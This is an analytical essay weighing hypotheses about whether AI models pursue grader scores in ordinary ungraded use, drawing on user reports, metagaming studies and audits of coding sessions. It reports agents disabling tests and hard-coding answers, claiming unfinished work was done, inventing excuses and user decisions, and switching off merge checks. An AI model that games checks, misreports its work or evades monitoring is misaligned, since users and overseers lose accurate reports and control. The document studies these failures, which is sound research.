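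The experiment would need a manageable 36 finetuned models (three style features × three rivals × four copies), as many as Højmark and colleagues trained for each o3 checkpoint. With 300 answers from each copy, sampling would give $\Delta$ a standard error of at most about 6 points, so a difference of 60 points would be easy to see. Variation between finetuning runs would add to that error.

The design would still not distinguish a schemer from every other agent whose gap disappears when it believes nobody is grading. To do that, the experimenter would also need to vary whether the model believes that low scores lead the developer to change it. A schemer seeks high scores partly to prevent such changes, so its gap should shrink if it believes its weights will stay fixed whatever it scores. The gap should stay the same for an agent that wants the score for its own sake.

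## Whether training-like conduct appears in everyday ungraded use

Until someone runs that experiment, evidence about ordinary use has to come from people who work with models every day and from researchers who read records of real sessions. They cannot control what a model believes about grading, but they can see whether the conduct that earns high scores in training also appears when nobody is scoring, and whether it looks like an attempt to satisfy a grader.

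### A model that cheats in tests but not at work

In 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reported using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, nearly every day and being unable to recall it cheating. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates how long a task AI agents can complete by giving them programming and research problems of different lengths. Sol cheated on these so often that METR couldn't assign it a meaningful score. The difference is puzzling because METR intends the problems to resemble real work, so someone who knew only the test result would expect Sol to be almost useless to a programmer.

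Much of that use was discussion of software design, where it is hard to say what would count as cheating. But Sol also behaved well when it had code to write. It left existing tests alone, even obsolete ones that nostalgebraist had to push it to delete, and its usual fault was following specifications too literally. It sometimes didn't mention flaws in its own work that it probably knew about. nostalgebraist thought training might explain this, but didn't consider it cheating.

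nostalgebraist's hypothesis, offered as something that should be tested, is that models can tell which contexts look as if they end in a score. In those contexts they would do whatever scores highest, as training taught them. Elsewhere they would keep the skills they learned but not the single-minded pursuit of a score, much as people who were good at exams don't look for a marking scheme in their jobs. Such a model would be close to a credence-weighted seeker, except that it might switch behavior as a learned response to certain kinds of prompt, without estimating the odds of being scored.

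METR's problems also differ from everyday programming in difficulty. One commenter described cheating as a last resort, because the agent might get caught. Suppose cheating has an expected score of 0.6, including that risk, and honest work scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A counterfactual reward-seeker then cheats whenever its chance of honest success is below 60%. It works honestly on a routine feature where that chance is 95% and cheats on a problem at the edge of its ability where the chance is 20%, even if it notices no difference in grading.

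Another commenter said the length of the run mattered. Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and Claude did good work when the commenter checked in often. But once, the commenter told an agent to keep going until a few hundred tests passed, and came back hours later to find that it had disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and hard-coded the answers to ten more. Nobody was training the agent, but the instruction could have come from a training task.

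A counterfactual reward-seeker could still be useful in conversation. Bronson Schoen, a researcher on the grader-gap experiments, said that developers commonly have models grade answers against rubrics written by other models, and probably train models on software design this way. An agent that imagined such a grader would give sensible design advice because that would score well.

The essay responded to incidents in 2026 in which models broke into outside systems during tests. These incidents provide little evidence about ungraded use, because the models were working on scored tasks in evaluations, where any of the reward-seekers described earlier could have acted the same way. They are better evidence that models can pursue a score through long and inventive plans, which are unlikely to come from habit alone.

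### Reflex and pursuit

nostalgebraist separates reflexes from the flexible pursuit of a score by asking how the behavior responds to evidence. A reflex stays the same whatever the context shows, whereas pursuit changes when the old method stops working. Imagine that every training sandbox had the same security hole. A model with a reflex would begin each session by typing the command that used to exploit it, even on a customer's machine where the command refers to a folder that doesn't exist. A model in pursuit of the same end would see the command fail and look for another way in.

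Nostalgebraist argues that, by this test, nearly all the faults ordinary users see are reflexes. The main example is the mannered prose of Claude Fable 5, which a language-model judge may have rewarded in training. A user can convince Fable that a phrase annoys them, and Fable can accurately explain why, but it keeps using the phrase.

This is better evidence against an approval-seeker than against a counterfactual reward-seeker. The user's complaint, like the café owner's dislike of flattery, doesn't change the score from a judge that only checks for a certain style. In a footnote, nostalgebraist infers that Fable's judge probably checks for style in this way, since a judge of user satisfaction would detect the complaint.

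According to The Deep Feed's (2026) summary of OpenAI's own analysis, training rewarded a playful style when ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality was switched on, and the model began to mention goblins and gremlins. These mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate in replies without that personality. An agent that understood its grader and acted for the score would have mentioned the creatures only with the personality on, so this habit does not look like reward-seeking. It probably spread through imitation, because OpenAI had reused the model's outputs as example answers, and the examples for GPT-5.5 mentioned many such creatures.

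Calculator hacking is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do sums while presenting this to users as a search. Jayjader, a forum user, quotes a passage in which OpenAI attributes the behavior to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. Calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behavior in real conversations. It persisted in GPT-5.4, at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 replies, or about one in 2,800, according to Williams, Sheahan and colleagues in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

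So conduct that a faulty grader rewarded can carry over into everyday use. A counterfactual reward-seeker would open the browser if it believed graders gave credit for it, but a model that had learned to open the browser whenever it saw a sum would behave the same way. Changing the model's beliefs about graders, as in the grader-gap experiments, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### The same task with and without a score

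A model that believes it is being graded should behave differently even when the task stays the same. nostalgebraist tested this informally, mostly with Claude models. In one version, a judge scored the model's work against a rubric, and the model saw the score and tried again. The model fixated on the rubric and found ways to satisfy it while missing its purpose. In the other version, nostalgebraist showed the model the rubric as a guide to what was wanted, gave it no scores and asked it to use its own judgement. The results were much closer to what nostalgebraist had hoped for, though perhaps slightly worse by the judge's standard.

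The two versions differ in more than the appearance of grading. A model told to raise a number may just be following instructions. Repeated attempts scored by an imperfect judge also favor work that the judge overrates, as in the earlier calculation with 1,000 plans, so the first version could produce worse work even if the model's motive were the same in both. A fairer test would allow the same number of attempts in both versions, hide the scores from the model in one of them, and ask people who hadn't seen the scores to rate the results.

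*Chasing the Public Score* studies a more controlled version of the first setup. A user repeatedly presses a coding agent to improve its score on a public test file whose correct labels are in the workspace. In a preliminary task, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited the labels within ten rounds. Again, the user had asked for a higher score, which an agent might take as permission. But many people now run agents this way at work, with a goal, a measure of progress and a loop that runs until the agent reaches the goal. If nostalgebraist is right, they are unintentionally recreating the conditions of training.

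### Aiming to look successful

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had a much worse experience with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, including the half-finished code conversion described earlier. On large, loosely specified tasks, the models skipped the harder parts and reported success. Once, Opus ran a script to set up new machines, saw errors showing it had failed, and said the job was done. On some kinds of very hard task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. Greenblatt calls the pattern apparent-success-seeking, because the AI tries to look as if it performed well even when this conflicts with its other objectives.

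Replying to nostalgebraist, Schoen cited Greenblatt and argued that nostalgebraist's essay gave too much weight to one person's good experience. Schoen said that many users find that models reward-hack fairly regularly in mundane coding, and pointed to the grader-gap results as evidence that models adapt to what they think graders want. nostalgebraist found the point about coding plausible and already accepted the one about graders, but replied that the essay's claim was about context and that the faults Greenblatt lists look like reflexes. Schoen considered this a far weaker claim than the essay had seemed to make, and asked what evidence would count against it. They did not agree on an experiment.

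I doubt that reflexes explain everything Greenblatt saw, because a fixed habit wouldn't adjust as Opus did. To stop Opus from quitting early, he gave it a checklist to complete, then a separate AI reviewer, then a mechanism that wouldn't let it exit until it output a sentence promising that it had finished. Opus kept finding ways around them. It cited time limits that didn't exist, listed unsolved problems as future work, and sometimes output the promise when it hadn't finished. It also took a hint from a human user much more seriously than a complaint from an AI reviewer.

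The model seemed to be trying to end the task, though, which is only loosely connected to any grader's score. Greenblatt guesses that training rewarded finishing early or penalised running out of space in the context window (the text a model can take in at once). Redwood Research also suggests a simpler explanation for poor work on tasks that are hard to check: models may lack good habits because training gave them so little feedback, and would do badly even if they were trying.

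Greenblatt's sessions also closely resembled training. He often ran agents unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability, and he expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to see fewer problems. A model that pursues scores only where it perceives grading could therefore have behaved well for nostalgebraist and badly for Greenblatt.

When Greenblatt had models build software exploits, a task where it can be useful to simulate parts of the attack at first, they sometimes presented mostly simulated results as complete successes. He could often prevent the worst cases by spelling out what counted as cheating and telling the models to keep checking for it, though they still overstated their progress in milder ways. This makes it less likely that the models cheat out of a reflex they can't override. The instructions might have worked because the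 models wanted to do as the user asked, or because the models inferred that a grader would check for cheating.

### Reasoning about graders in real conversations

If models worked for an imagined grader everywhere, some sign of it might appear in their reasoning. In March 2026, Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published a study with OpenAI of what they call metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario described in the prompt. For example, a model with an impossible coding task might wonder whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer. Such reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model hasn't decided whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and even if its guesses about the grader are wrong.

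Metagaming increased during the capabilities-focused part of o3's training, even in tasks where the total length of the reasoning hardly changed. It also depended on incentives. In one test, reasoning about evaluation grew over training when the developers told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, but not when they said that scoring below the threshold would. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, which had further safety training, metagaming fell from 55% to 3% of samples in a test about falsifying logs, but only from 62% to 58% on the impossible coding task.

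Metagaming is rare in real use. After manual review, the researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal Codex conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The models showed no awareness of being in deployment in any of the confirmed cases.

Williams and colleagues compared how GPT-5.2 behaved in real ChatGPT conversations and in several kinds of test. A separate copy of the model read each record and judged whether it came from an evaluation.

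| GPT-5.2's work | Judged to be an evaluation | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 29% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |

The first column supports nostalgebraist's premise that models can tell the two kinds of context apart, often from a cue as simple as a request to write a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations that the copy mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The copy's judgements show what the model can distinguish when asked, but it may not make the same distinctions while it works.

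The mathematics row makes the second column harder to interpret. The copy recognised nearly all of those problems as tests, yet GPT-5.2 seldom reasoned about oversight while solving them, perhaps because only the right answer could score. Reasoning about oversight may be rare in ordinary chat for the same reason. The conversations also exclude Codex and business use, where an agent has more chances to exploit tests. And a model can try to satisfy a grader without mentioning one, as o3 sometimes did.

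nostalgebraist objected to the concept of metagaming itself, because what lies outside the story depends on what the prompt's author had in mind. One author might think of a task and its grading as separate, while another expects the model to consider how someone will judge the work. The model sees the same words either way and has to guess. Schoen agreed that the concept is loose and needs improving, but thought it still picks out something real, such as a model that decides not to cheat only because a monitor might be watching. For everyday use this is the more worrying case, since good conduct of that kind could stop when the model thinks nobody is looking.

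### What records of coding sessions show

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports how often coding agents oversold their work or evaded monitoring in about 8,600 real sessions. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from Transluce's own work. Transluce used a language model to look for both behaviors. Overselling means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's work without the user's permission.

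| Sessions | Overselling | Severe overselling | Monitor evasion | Severe monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 34.7% | 1.8% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Overselling is therefore common in at least some everyday use, but most of it is mild. A session counts as overselling if it contains even one unsupported claim, even if the agent corrects itself later. In one borderline example, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" after deploying it, although it couldn't log in to see the page. In a severe case, a tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen blank answers, and the agent made up a decision for each and saved them to a file for other agents to follow.

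These figures don't contradict nostalgebraist's experience with Sol. Over three quarters of the SWE-chat sessions that the judge checked for overselling used Opus 4.6, and the large gap between the two sets of sessions suggests that the figures depend heavily on who is using the agent and for what.

One agent skipped a repository's automatic checks by reflex. It did so on its first attempt to save its changes, before any check had failed and without any reasoning about the checks. Another agent found that the main branch required a reviewer's approval and a passing check, and it switched off both requirements, merged its work and switched them back on. A fixed habit is a poor explanation for the second case, because the agent adapted its method to the obstacle.

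Even so, the agents' stated reasons were mostly about getting the job done. Before disabling checks, they often called doing so "pragmatic" or said the change was too small for the full process. A grader that looked only at the finished work might reward disabling checks, and a counterfactual reward-seeker could disable them for that reason. But an agent that was just impatient to finish would reason the same way, and Transluce describes the usual motive as overeagerness.

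Almost half the severe evasions came from one user, whose sessions had detailed rules about reviews and who may log what. That much formal checking made the sessions more like training environments than a casual conversation is, which could have prompted the agents to pursue a score. The agents also had many more rules to break, and an evasion can't occur in a session with no review process. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

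OpenAI used 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents based on GPT-5.4 to simulate how GPT-5.5 would behave in the same situations, and found GPT-5.5 more misaligned in most categories. The simulations start from real requests, so the model has few clues that it is being tested. But counting how often each type of misbehavior occurs doesn't show why the model misbehaved.

### Comparing the hypotheses

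There are three broad explanations for this behavior. Models might act for an imagined grader everywhere, as counterfactual reward-seekers do. They might act for a grader only when they think they are being graded. Or they might repeat what training rewarded, with no grader in mind.

| Observation | Counterfactual seeking everywhere | Seeking where grading is perceived | Reflexes |
|---|---|---|---|
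| Sol cheats often in METR's tests | Expected | Expected | Possible if the cheats are familiar |
| Sol doesn't cheat in nostalgebraist's daily work | Possible if honest work would score best | Expected | Possible if nothing triggers them |
| Fable's style survives complaints | Possible if the judge checks only style | Not explained | Expected |
| Goblins spread beyond the "Nerdy" personality | Poor fit | Poor fit | Expected |
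| Calculator hacking in real chats | Expected if graders seem to reward it | Poor fit | Expected |
| Opus invents new excuses to stop | Possible | Possible, since the runs resemble training | Poor fit |
| Reasoning about oversight is rarer in real chats than in tests | Possible if it goes unspoken or has little to gain | Expected | No clear prediction |
| An agent removes a merge requirement and restores it | Possible | Possible | Poor fit |

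Reflexes can't be the whole explanation, because they fit some cases in the table poorly and because the grader gap shows models following preferences they had only just learned. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested exploited flawed task specifications, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning substantially increased the rate. But those results come from tests, so they don't show how much models pursue scores in ordinary work.

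The first hypothesis does not clearly fail in most rows, partly because it doesn't specify which grader the model imagines. Good behavior can be explained by a careful imagined grader, and bad behavior by a careless one. The hypothesis makes a firm prediction only when researchers know independently what the model thinks graders reward. Of these observations, calculator hacking comes closest to meeting that condition because its cause in training is known, but a reflex explains it equally well.

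The second hypothesis has a different weakness. Developers also grade the conversations they use to train a model's personality, and one commenter asked why models don't try to trick those judges in chat as they exploit tests in code. Tricking them may be too hard, or pleasant prose may already earn close to the maximum score. The trigger may also be narrower than grading in general. Another commenter suggested that models look for shortcuts when a question seems to have an answer key, which a coding benchmark has and a conversation about design usually doesn't.

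nostalgebraist's own view combines the second and third hypotheses, and I think it fits these observations best, though Greenblatt's and Transluce's cases suggest that more than reflex reaches ordinary users. Much of its advantage over counterfactual seeking rests on one person's experience with Sol. The earlier table of predictions turns on what an agent does once it is sure that nobody is grading, and none of these observations captures that moment. A strong case for counterfactual seeking would be a deployed model that recognised a session as ungraded, worked out what a flawed grader would have rewarded, and did that at the customer's expense.
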